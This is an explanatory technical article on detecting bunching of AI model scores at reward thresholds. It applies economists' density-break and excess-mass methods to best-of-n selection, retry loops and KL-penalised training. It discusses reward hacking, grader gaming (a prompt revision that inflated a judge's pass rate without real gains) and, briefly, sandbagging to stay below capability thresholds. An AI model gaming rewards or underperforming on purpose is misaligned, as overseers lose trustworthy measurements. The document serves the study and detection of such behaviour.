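# Detecting optimisation pressure at reward thresholds in model output distributions

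## What it means for scores to be pushed against a threshold

Suppose an exam is marked from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 65. The examiners count the papers at each mark and find a great many at 65, hardly any at 63 or 64, and ordinary numbers everywhere else. Differences in students' knowledge would not produce this pattern, so the pass mark probably influenced the marks.

But nobody can tell from the pile alone how it arose. Teachers may have rechecked failing papers and found a missing point. Students near the line may have worked just hard enough to pass. Some who got 64 may have retaken the exam, with only their second mark recorded. Or the chart that converts raw points into marks may have no entry for 63 or 64, in which case the pile formed without anyone trying to get marks over the line. The pile also doesn't show whether the students at 65 know less than their mark implies.

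Developers of AI systems face the same puzzle because they also attach consequences to fixed scores. A score here is the number that a test, a program or another model gives to one output of an AI system, or to one run of an evaluation. A threshold is a fixed score at which the reward or consequence changes. Optimisation pressure is any process of training, selection or deliberate choice that makes some scores more likely because of the rewards or consequences attached to them. Much of the method for detecting it comes from economists, who have looked for such pressure for years in the behaviour of people and firms near tax thresholds.

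### Where the scores come from

A grader can be a simple program. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a set of tools the company is phasing out, describes programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer and return a number from 0 to 1. Where no program can judge the answer, a second language model can grade it. In one set-up in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and that rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the reward.

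Reinforcement learning uses such numbers as rewards for a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that receive higher rewards more probable. When the aim is to please people, asking a person about every answer would be too slow, so developers collect human judgements and train a separate reward model to predict them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that this reward model is only a proxy for human preference. Training that pushes too hard against it may produce outputs that score highly but that people do not prefer.

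Selection can raise scores without any training. In best-of-n selection, a developer or user draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the result as the maximum of n independent draws from a reference distribution, which is the model's output distribution before selection. If a single answer passes a test with probability 0.2, the best of four answers passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, nearly triple the original rate. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that developers can also keep revising a standing prompt until the scores go up.

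A safety classifier also produces scores, but these estimate whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that returns a verdict, a category of harm and a confidence score. An application might block a request that the classifier flags as cyber-abuse with high confidence, and send less certain cases to a human reviewer.

### Where the thresholds are

The nearest thing to a pass mark in AI training is a reward that pays out only above some level of quality. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MedLoc-R1*, train a model to draw a box around a lesion or another target in a medical image. The usual measure of success is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one: the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. A common reward is

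r = 1 if overlap ≥ τ, and r = 0 otherwise,

with τ often set at 0.5. A box with an overlap of 0.51 earns exactly what a box at 0.95 earns, and a box at 0.49 earns nothing. OpenAI advises against grading of this sort and recommends a score that rises gradually, so that training can register small improvements.

Length limits are also thresholds, with the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the score. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), an answer that exceeds the maximum length earns −1, which is less than a wrong answer earns. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested a reward that penalised answers longer than a budget L. The trained model's answers stayed within budget but were very short and unhelpful, rather than clustered just under L, so pressure from a threshold does not always produce a cluster of scores next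 to it.

Outputs can also crowd against a limit that the reward does not target. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose training reward favoured certain surface features of the text, and training drove its outputs to the token budget. The reward seems to have lengthened outputs until the budget stopped them. Crowding at a limit is therefore weak evidence that reaching the limit was rewarded.

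Safety limits usually act on high scores. One arrangement in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) blocks every prompt that the classifier gives a probability of harm of 0.5 or more. Another lets prompts below 0.3 straight through and blocks those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, which is released only if the classifier scores it below 0.5. Anyone who wants a reply has a reason to lower the score, so the place to look for a cluster of scores is just below the cut-off.

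AI companies also apply limits to whole models. Anthropic reported that a variant of its model Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it ties to its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. If a high score brings restrictions, a system or its developer may gain from a low one, and researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Some limits, however, do not depend on a single score. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research partly because the model is not close to substituting for the company's own researchers and engineers, and a judgement of that kind produces no distribution of scores to examine.

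### Two distributions, and why the pass rate is not enough

We can call the pile at 65 too large only if we have some idea of how large it should have been. This requires comparing the observed distribution, which consists of the scores graders actually gave after training or selection, with a counterfactual distribution of the scores the same system would have produced if the threshold had no consequence. In the World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, an introduction for economists, Bachas, Kondylis and Loeser call the latter the "manipulation-free counterfactual" and use the comparison to work out what fraction of people moved. They use "bunching" to mean the tendency to end up at a threshold. Here it means a concentration of scores close to the threshold, on the rewarded side.

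Suppose that about 30 papers would fall at each mark near 65 if nothing depended on passing. In one case, better teaching raises every paper's mark, by 1.4 on average. In the other, teaching stays the same and markers raise 42 failing papers to exactly 65.

| Papers at each mark | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on passing | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
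| Better teaching | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Markers lift papers to 65 | 28 | 14 | 6 | 72 | 30 | 30 |

In both versions 42 more students pass, so the pass rate is the same. The versions differ only in the counts on either side of the pass mark. The surplus of 42 papers at 65 is called the excess mass, and the shortfall of 42 papers below 65 is called the missing mass.

If the teaching has improved since last year, last year's marks would be a poor estimate of what this year's students would have scored without a pass mark, because last year's students were weaker. A similar problem arises in AI training, which can improve a model and push its scores against a threshold at the same time.

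Yang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when deciding when to make their reward stricter. Besides the share of boxes that clear the threshold τ, they track the margin, which is the average overlap minus τ, and they raise τ only once the margin is large enough (0.10, for instance). The margin improves on the pass rate, but because it is an average, it can hide a cluster of boxes at the threshold. With τ at 0.5, the margin is 0.2 both for a model whose boxes all overlap by 0.7 and for a model with half its boxes at 0.9 and half at 0.5.

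An experiment in *OPERA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a pass rate can mislead. The researchers trained a system that finds and outlines objects in video, using different overlap thresholds, and then measured the quality of the finished outlines on a separate scale from 0 to 100. Four-fifths of the training reward depended on boxes clearing the threshold, and the rest on correct formatting.

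With the threshold at 0.5, the reward rose to 0.80 and quality reached 53.3. With the threshold at 0.3, the reward rose nearly as high, to about 0.75, but quality was only 26.7, below the 37.9 that the underlying model scored without the training or the system's two helper stages. Ni and colleagues attribute the low quality at 0.3 to oversized boxes. A box that contains the whole target and has three times its area has an overlap of one third, so it passes at 0.3 and fails at 0.5. The paper reports only one result for each setting, but the gap is wide enough that chance seems unlikely to explain all of it.

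### Goodhart's law

Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in the 1970s that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalises this idea using a threshold. A system has a set of possible states s. A regulator cares about a goal G(s) but cannot observe it, so it relies on a proxy M(s) and admits only the states where M(s) ≥ c, a cut-off it chooses. In the exam example, s is a student's paper, G(s) is what the student knows, M(s) is the mark and c is 65.

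Even this simple arrangement produces a Goodhart effect. Suppose each mark is the sum of true knowledge and random error, both of which follow a bell curve. True knowledge averages 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and the error averages zero with a standard deviation of 6. Papers marked 65 or above then have an average mark of about 71.4, but their average true knowledge is about 67.3. For papers marked exactly 65, average true knowledge is about 63. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and argue that no choice of measure can avoid it, because selecting for high marks also selects for lucky errors.

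In that example, the cut-off only sorts existing papers. Nobody has altered a mark or changed how they study, so marks don't pile up at 65. Goodhart's law can therefore apply without bunching, and a smooth histogram does not guarantee that the proxy still tracks the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe other forms in which the link between M and G breaks down further. Selection can push the system into extreme regions where the old relationship no longer holds. The regulator's intervention can also break the link, as can another agent with different aims. Their example of a teacher who changes marks is one of these cases, because M goes up while learning stays the same. If the teacher changes only the marks that fall just short, this produces the pile at 65.

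In AI training, G is what the developers want and M is the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, observes that the two tend to rise together early on and diverge once training reaches outputs unlike those on which the reward was reliable. The survey defines reward hacking as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while making the true objective worse. Because this definition concerns distributions, a histogram of proxy scores can provide evidence of the shift, but it cannot show whether the true objective got worse.

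### Detecting pressure, measuring it and judging it

A finding of bunching can support different claims, which need different evidence. The weakest claim is that pressure existed, which requires only showing that 72 papers at 65 is more than the counterfactual and chance would allow. Estimating the strength of the pressure requires a more detailed counterfactual. In the table, 90 papers would have scored 62, 63 or 64 without pressure, and 42 of them moved up to 65, so the pressure affected about 47 per cent of the near misses. If the true counterfactual had 40 papers at 65 instead of 30, there would still be an excess, but the estimate would be smaller.

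A histogram of marks can't show whether the pressure did harm, because that depends on G. Finding out requires re-marking the papers blind or following the students afterwards. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues make all three claims about New York's school exams, and on the last they find that inflated marks helped some students and hurt others. For AI graders, OpenAI recommends comparing a model's results under the automated grader with those under expert human evaluation. A model that has learned to exploit the grader will do well with the grader but badly with the experts.

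In practice, optimisation pressure can also occur without meeting the survey's definition of reward hacking. In *Better Call Reward*, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed flat near zero. The pressure was obviously strong, but this would not quite count as reward hacking under that definition because the true reward did not fall.

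Honest effort can also make scores pile up at a threshold. *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a study of 9,789,093 marathon finishing times, finds bunching at round numbers such as four hours and attributes it to planning and to changes of effort near the finish line. The working-paper version adds that explicit rewards cannot explain the pattern. Runners who finish just under four hours did run that fast. Professional baseball players likewise try to end the season with a batting average just above .300 rather than just below, according to *Round Numbers as Goals*.

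Sometimes values pile up at a threshold because of whoever records them. Luu's *Suspicious discontinuities* discusses American drug cases in which charges bunched at 280 grams of cocaine after a 2010 law moved the trigger for a ten-year minimum sentence to that amount. The study that Luu describes found that about 30 per cent of prosecutors accounted for the change and that seizures did not, although many readers blamed the police.

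A model under training can reach a threshold by doing better work, like the marathon runner, or by just getting the score over the line, like the obliging marker, and the choice of threshold may decide which. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, a threshold of 0.3 left the full system worse than the untrained model. With a threshold of 0.5, the same kind of training raised quality from 37.9 to 42.1 before any helper stage was added. Both thresholds put pressure on the model, but at 0.5 the way to earn the reward was to draw better boxes.

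## What training and selection do to a score distribution in theory

In the exam example, scores piled up at 65 because markers raised the marks of papers that had only just failed. Other ways of raising the pass rate leave different patterns, and best-of-n selection leaves no trace at the threshold.

To see why, start with the reference model, meaning the model before any training or selection on the score. Let f(s) be the density of its scores, which is the height of a very fine histogram at the score s, and let F(s) be the share of its scores at or below s. With the threshold at c, a share F(c) of its outputs fail and the rest pass. Suppose also that f runs smoothly through c, so that any break there must come from the process under study. (In practice an analyst has to estimate f, which is a separate problem.)

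### Keeping the best of several draws

In best-of-n selection, the winning output scores s or less only if all n independent draws do, which happens with probability F(s)ⁿ. The density is the rate at which this probability grows as s rises:

g(s) = n F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ f(s).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same result as a multiplier on the probability of each output. With n = 4, the multiplier is close to 0 for the worst outputs, 0.5 for a median output and close to 4 for the best. The multiplier rises smoothly and does not depend on the pass mark c, so more outputs pass wherever c is set.

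KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, averaged over the new distribution, and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The formula for best-of-n gives ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that this depends only on n, so it is the same for every prompt. The true figure is slightly lower because a language model's outputs are discrete, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) estimates it from the outputs' probabilities.

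### Retrying until an output passes

Now suppose a developer draws one output, keeps it if it passes, and otherwise tries again, up to n times. If nothing passes, the developer keeps the last draw. A failing output survives only if it comes last, after n − 1 other failures, so for scores below c

g(s) = F(c)ⁿ⁻¹ f(s).

A passing output can come first, or second after one failure, and so on. Adding up these cases gives, for scores at or above c,

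g(s) = [1 + F(c) + … + F(c)ⁿ⁻¹] f(s) = [(1 − F(c)ⁿ) / (1 − F(c))] f(s).

Each side of the threshold c has a single multiplier, so the histogram keeps its shape on both sides but is lower below c and higher above it, with a step at c. Outputs far above c gain by the same factor as those just above it, so there is no spike just above c.

Retrying is best-of-n with only two possible scores, pass and fail. *BOND* (2024) derives an exact formula for best-of-n when outputs can tie, and with only those two scores it reduces to the two multipliers above. Whether best-of-n leaves a step therefore depends on the score used for selection. Ranking programs by the share of tests they pass leaves no step, but checking only whether that share has reached 80 per cent leaves a step at 80 per cent.

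### Training on a pass mark

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that holds the model near its reference. The aim is to maximise

average reward − b × KL divergence from the reference model,

where a larger b means a tighter hold. Write p(y) for the reference model's probability of an output y, q(y) for the trained model's probability and r(y) for the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to handle the condition that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

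r(y) − b [ln(q(y)/p(y)) + 1] + constant = 0,

and rearranging gives

q(y) ∝ p(y) e^(r(y)/b).

The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same form in statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

With a threshold reward, r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training therefore multiplies every passing output by e^(1/b) and every failing output by 1, then divides everything by

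Z = F(c) + (1 − F(c)) e^(1/b)

so that the probabilities add up to 1. The density just above c ends up e^(1/b) times as high as the density just below it. As with retrying, there is a step and no spike. If the reward were the score itself, the multiplier would be e^(s/b), which is smooth, and there would be no step either.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) works out the pass-or-fail case in full. The trained model's pass rate is (1 − F(c)) e^(1/b) / Z, and no other distribution with that pass rate is closer to the reference in KL divergence. As b shrinks towards zero, the probability of a failing output also falls to zero, and the passing outputs keep their original proportions.

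Retrying also applies one multiplier to failures and another to passes. So for any number of retries, there is a value of b at which training would give every output the same probability as retrying does. A step at c therefore cannot show whether the model was trained or an untrained model was run in a retry loop.

### Edits that stop at the threshold

Scores pile up at a threshold c only if the effort spent on an output depends on its distance from c. Suppose raising an output's score by one unit takes k units of effort, and a pass is worth 1 unit of effort. Revising an output with a score s below c is then worthwhile only if k(c − s) is less than 1. Outputs within w = 1/k below c therefore move up, and those further down stay where they are. Revision stops once the score crosses c because a higher score brings no extra reward.

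Revising every near miss empties the window just below the threshold, which held a share F(c) − F(c − w) of all outputs, and moves that share to c or slightly above. This leaves a hole next to a spike, as in the exam table. If only some near misses get revised, the hole is partial, and if the revisions are coarse, the spike spreads over roughly the size of one revision.

Training with a KL penalty can also concentrate scores near the threshold c if the reward penalises something that rises with the score, such as length when better answers are longer. If the reward is 1 for a pass minus k for each unit of score, the multiplier above c becomes e^((1 − ks)/b). This shrinks as s rises, so passing scores shift towards c.

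### A worked example

In this example, the reference scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the threshold is 1. Without optimisation, 15.9 per cent of outputs pass. The table shows how many of every 1,000 outputs fall in each of four bands around the threshold under each process. The last row assumes that the window for edits is 0.2 wide and that edited outputs land in the first band above the threshold.

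| Process | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.2–1.4 | Pass rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 62 | 53 | 44 | 34 | 15.9% | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 108 | 115 | 112 | 101 | 49.9% | 0.64 |
| Up to 4 tries | 37 | 32 | 137 | 108 | 49.9% | 0.31 |
| Training, b = 0.5 | 31 | 26 | 160 | 126 | 58.2% | 0.46 |
| Edits within 0.2 | 62 | 0 | 97 | 34 | 21.2% | at least 0.08 |

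Best-of-4 and four tries have the same pass rate because both fail only when four independent draws all fail, which has probability 0.841⁴, or 0.501. But four tries multiply the number of failing outputs by 0.60 and the number of passing outputs by 3.14, which creates a jump of 5.3 to 1 at the threshold. The counts in the two middle bands differ by only 4.3 to 1 because the reference distribution is falling there. Training with b at about 0.60 would produce the same row as four tries.

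The best-of-4 row has no break, although its histogram has a hump that peaks at about 0.94, close to the pass mark of 1. The closeness is a coincidence, because with 16 draws the peak would move to about 1.64 while the pass mark stayed at 1. An analyst who looked for a hump near the pass mark, rather than a break at it, could easily mistake this hump for an effect of the pass mark.

Training with b = 0.5 gives a jump of e², or 7.4 to 1. Selection can approximate this by drawing n outputs and picking one with probability proportional to e^(r/b). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between this procedure and the ideal trained model shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Four draws are too few to get close here, giving a pass rate of 37.6 per cent and a jump of 3.2 to 1.

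Edits leave the most conspicuous pattern but change the pass rate least, moving only 5.3 per cent of outputs. Their KL divergence is larger when the edited scores bunch more tightly. It is at least 0.08 nats if the scores land within 0.2 above the threshold, and at least 0.11 nats if they land within 0.05 above it. If they all land at exactly 1, the divergence is infinite, because the reference model produces that exact score with probability zero.

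### Why a bigger break does not mean more pressure

Best-of-4 moves the distribution about twice as far as four tries do, measured by KL divergence, and leaves no break. The KL divergence of any of these processes is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the change in the pass rate and is 0.31 nats for both. The second comes from favouring some outputs over others among the passes and among the failures. It is zero for four tries and 0.32 nats for best-of-4, which favours good passes over bare passes and near misses over bad failures. A test for a break at c cannot detect this second kind of pressure. Research on published p-values includes theorems about a similar question, which is what forms of p-hacking (choosing among analyses by whether the result is statistically significant) a histogram can reveal.

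Equal jumps can also go with very different amounts of movement. After training with b = 0.5, the jump is 7.4 to 1 whatever the reference pass rate was. But the model moves by 0.46 nats if 15.9 per cent of outputs passed to begin with, and by less than 0.1 nats if 1 per cent or 90 per cent did. We can calculate b from the jump, as 1 divided by its natural logarithm. Dymetman makes a related complaint about b as a setting, because the value needed to reach a given pass rate depends on the starting rate. To reach 90 per cent, b has to be about 0.23 for a model that starts at 10 per cent and about 0.45 for one that starts at 50 per cent.

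KL divergence is an imperfect measure of pressure too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning required more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the model and to over-optimise it, and concluded that KL divergence is inadequate for comparing the two methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also notes that training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, produces a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n.

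Wahi shows that KL divergence limits how much the grader's average error can change. If the error always lies within a range of width M, the change is at most M√(KL/2). With M = 1, that is 0.56 for best-of-4 and 0.39 for four tries. The actual change may be far smaller. In a small example, an optimiser that moves only 0.013 nats from the starting distribution can end up with a more inflated score than one that moves 0.28 nats, because the first moves towards the one output that the grader overrates.

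### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares optimisation acting on the model's weights, on the selection of its outputs, and on the standing prompt. The formulas above cover the first two, but there is no equivalent for prompts. Limiting a prompt's length does not limit how far the model's behaviour moves, since a single line of instruction can change it a great deal.

A revised prompt can also shift every score at once. If it raised all the scores in the example by 1, half of them would pass, the KL divergence would be 0.5 nats and there would be no break. From the histogram alone, this would look like an improvement in the model even if it wasn't one. Wahi reports a production system in which a prompt revision raised the pass rate for one of a model judge's criteria from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying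 defects.

Wahi calculates what each of the three methods would do to an imaginary model with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. One faulty grader overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces. With this grader, training and selection first raise the true reward to about 0.67 and 0.68 respectively, then lower it as optimisation pressure increases. Under best-of-n selection, it eventually falls to 0.10. Under simulated prompt revision, which can shift the outputs in only one direction and by a limited amount, it ends at 0.60.

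The other grader overrates the output that was initially the most common. With this grader, all three methods do harm, and prompt revision lowers the true reward to 0.04. The limits that protected prompt revision from the first grader's errors therefore did not help with the second. The example is much simpler than a language model, since it has only five outputs and an invented rule for how prompts act, but it does show that the three methods cannot be given a fixed ranking by danger.

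Real systems also combine prompting, selection and training. A prompt can make an exploit common, best-of-n can then amplify it, and training on the selected outputs can build it into the model. Adding the KL divergences of the separate steps does not necessarily give a bound on the overall divergence. A histogram of the final scores would show the combined effect, but not how much each step contributed.

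### "Hacking thresholds" are not pass marks

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al.) uses the word "threshold" differently. Its "hacking threshold" is the strength of optimisation beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. In best-of-n, the strength is n, the number of draws. In the softened version, it is the weight given to the score. In a variant the paper introduces, where the number of draws is random, it is the parameter that sets the average number of draws.

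In Wahi's five-output model, the true reward under best-of-n against the first faulty grader peaks at n = 8, so the hacking threshold is eight draws rather than a particular score. No output has a score of eight, and the histogram does not change abruptly between n = 8 and n = 9.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a family of methods that includes best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Proxy rewards alone are not enough to find the turning point, so their method also uses true rewards.

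"Optimisation pressure" also has a technical meaning. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use it for a number between 0 and 1 that rises as they weaken the penalty that keeps an agent from purely seeking reward. They trained agents on proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, and found that the true reward eventually dropped in 19.3 per cent of experiments. As with Khalaf and colleagues, the point where the true reward starts to drop is a level of optimisation effort and doesn't correspond to a fixed score.

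### Pooling many prompts

A real record of scores usually mixes prompts of varying difficulty. If the prompts all share the same c and b, the density just above c is e^(1/b) times the density just below it for each prompt, and therefore also for the pooled scores.

The rest of the pooled distribution's shape after training can't be predicted from the pooled reference distribution alone, because the divisor Z depends on each prompt's pass rate. In an example with two equally common prompts and b = 0.5, scores on the easy prompt are centred on 1 before training, and half of them pass. Scores on the hard prompt are centred on −1, and 2.3 per cent pass. Training raises these pass rates to 88.1 and 14.7 per cent, for an overall rate of 51.4 per cent. Multiplying the passing side of the pooled reference distribution, which has a pass rate of 26.1 per cent, by 7.4 and renormalising would give a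 prediction of 72.3 per cent.

Pooling can also create a false sign of bunching. The ratio of the pooled density after training to the pooled reference density is 0.86 at a score of −2, 0.31 just below the threshold, 2.32 just above it, and 1.77 at a score of 3. This looks like missing mass below the threshold and excess mass above it, as if near misses had been moved across.

Pooling scores from easy and hard prompts can make it look as if training acted specifically on outputs near the threshold, even when it multiplied the frequency of every pass on a given prompt by one factor and every failure by another. Training reduces failures most on the easy prompt, where they lie mostly near the threshold, while failures on the hard prompt are spread further down. It increases passes most on the hard prompt, where nearly all of them are close to the threshold. Plotting the prompts separately removes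 this misleading pattern, if there are enough outputs for each.

Some training methods also give each prompt its own jump. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, draws a group of answers to a prompt and rescales their rewards by the group's average and standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that, for a pass-or-fail reward, this changes the gap between the rewards for passing and failing from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass. The jump is then e^(1/(b√(p(1 − p)))). With b = 2, the jump is 2.7 to 1 for a prompt that the model passes half the time, 5.3 to 1 at a pass rate of 10 per cent, and 36 to 1 at 2 per cent.

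The jump in the pooled record would be an average of the jumps for individual prompts, weighted by how many of each prompt's scores lie close to the threshold. Since p is the pass rate at the previous round of training, the weights and the jumps both keep changing as the model improves.

### Where the formulas fail

The formulas for training describe the best possible solution, and real training may fall far short of it. Mroueh trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems with b = 0.1. Under the formula, GRPO should multiply the odds of a correct answer by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, so a question that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of success should end above 99 per cent. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. The test questions were not in the training set, which may account for part of the shortfall, and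 Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors. Whatever the cause, it would be unwise to estimate b from a jump in such a model's scores.

Some developers drop the KL penalty. As Dymetman explains, every distribution that always passes then earns the same reward, so the objective gives no reason to keep the original proportions among passing outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised model of simple training in which each outcome's update is multiplied by its current probability. If two outcomes have the same reward, the more common one grows faster, and the gap keeps widening. On a test grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one.

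In the worked example, the most common passing scores are the ones just above the threshold. If each band of scores behaved like one of these outcomes, the lowest passing band would grow fastest, and the histogram would show a pile just above the threshold even without any edits. This is only a possibility, because a language model's outputs may not fall into such neat groups.

Sinha and colleagues say that the feedback operates with or without a KL penalty, but their derivation covers only an objective without one. A penalty opposes the feedback, and if training reached the penalised optimum, equally rewarded outputs would keep their original proportions. Dymetman shows why training might not reach it. In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols and passes if the first and last match. Nine sequences pass, but each symbol the model generates depends only on the one before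 it, so the model cannot represent the ideal solution. With b = 0.1, training put 97 per cent of the probability on a single sequence. When b was small, some collapse also occurred in a model that could represent the ideal solution. In a histogram, such a collapse would produce a spike at the score of the remaining outputs, which could be anywhere above c.

If a second reward varies smoothly with the score near c, the jump there stays at e^(1/b), but the pass rate can end up almost anywhere. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how rare outputs with very high rewards can dominate their group. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, except that one failure in a hundred earns 3 for some other quality. With b = 0.5, the pass rate in the worked example rises only to 21.7 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent without the exception. If the failures that earn 3 all score far below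 c, the jump at c is still 7.4 to 1. If they are spread evenly among the failures, it shrinks to 1.5 to 1.

Finally, graders make random errors. Suppose the grader adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the true score and applies the threshold to the result. Training can favour outputs that usually pass, but it cannot control the error. An output that passes with probability P gets the multiplier e^(P/b). With b = 0.5, the multiplier rises from 1.4 at a true score of 0.8 to 2.7 at 1.0 and 5.4 at 1.2, so it increases gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. If someone then regrades the trained model's outputs, new errors smooth the rise further, and the distribution of recorded grades has no break.

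With retrying, by contrast, the recorded grades keep their full step at c however noisy the grader is, because the grade used to decide whether to keep an output is also the one recorded. Regrading the kept outputs would smooth the step away. A sharp break in a noisy grader's grades therefore points more to someone selecting or altering outputs by those grades than to training with a KL penalty.

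## How excess mass and density breaks are estimated

In the worked example above, retrying up to four times made the density 5.3 times as high just above the pass mark as just below it, a ratio calculated from a formula. An analyst with real data has only a list of scores and must estimate both densities from the outputs near the threshold. Economists have two kinds of tool for this. Density-break tests compare the density on the two sides of the threshold, and bunching estimators estimate how many scores have moved across it.

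### Testing for a break

Density break tests were first developed to check regression discontinuity designs. Economists often use these designs to estimate effects such as a scholarship's effect on students, by comparing those who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below. The comparison fails if some students can control which side they land on. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If some patients learn of the plan, room A will be crowded. McCrary's test checks for this kind of crowding on one side of a cut-off.

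The test starts from a histogram with very narrow bins, placed so that no bin contains scores from both sides of the threshold c. It then fits a straight line to the heights of the bins on each side separately. The bins nearest c get the most weight, and those further away than a distance h, the bandwidth, get none. Each line gives an estimate of the density where it reaches c: f₋ from below and f₊ from above. The size of the break is

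θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

which is zero if the two heights agree. With N scores in the record, the standard error of θ is approximately

√[ (24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (N h) ].

An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero counts as evidence of a break.

In the worked example, θ is 1.66 for four tries. At a bandwidth of 0.3, 1,000 outputs give a standard error of about 0.36, so the break is 4.6 standard errors from zero and easy to detect. With 100 outputs, the standard error is 1.15, and an analyst could easily miss the break. For best-of-4, the true θ is zero, so there is no break to detect even with more outputs.

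The choice of bandwidth, h, matters a good deal. If h is too large, the straight lines are fitted to a long stretch of a curved distribution and reach c at the wrong height. If h is too small, few scores are left to estimate from. McCrary finds that bin width makes little difference as long as h is more than about ten times as large. He gives an automatic rule for h and suggests halving the result to reduce the error from curvature, but he prefers to choose h by eye from the histogram, using the rule as a guide. In simulations with 1,000 observations and no true break, the test falsely detected a break between 4 and 7 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent.

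McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. It found no break at the winning line in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where nobody could have coordinated enough voters to produce a surplus of narrow wins. It found strong evidence of a break in votes on bills inside the House. Members know one another, vote in public and can trade favours, and bills that leaders expect to pass narrowly are the most likely to reach the floor.

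In *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018) estimate the density without a histogram, so the analyst chooses a bandwidth but no bins. They calculate the share of scores at or below each value. The density is the slope of this share as the value rises, so they fit a smooth curve to the share near c and take the curve's slope. They do this separately for the scores below and above c, multiply each slope by the share of all scores on that side, and divide the difference between the two results by its standard error.

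The recommended version also accounts for curvature by picking the bandwidth that works best for a quadratic curve, then running the test with a cubic one. Using the same curve for both steps would leave some error from curvature in the estimate, and the test would find breaks too often.

One illustration of the method uses Head Start, an American programme for poor children. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for money, ranking counties by a poverty index built from the 1960 census. A county could hardly have altered its census figures in advance, so there should be no break in density at the cutoff, and the test found none (p = 0.25, or 0.61 if both sides share a bandwidth). McCrary's test agreed (p = 0.89). These results are reassuring about false alarms, but a case with no manipulation cannot show which test is better at detecting it.

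### What a break test can miss

McCrary's test works only if the pressure acts in one direction. Suppose a school sends everyone who fails an exam to summer school, which helps some pupils and harms others. Teachers might fail a few pupils who had just passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass an equal number who had just failed but would be harmed by it. The number of pupils on each side of the pass mark would be unchanged, so the test would find nothing.

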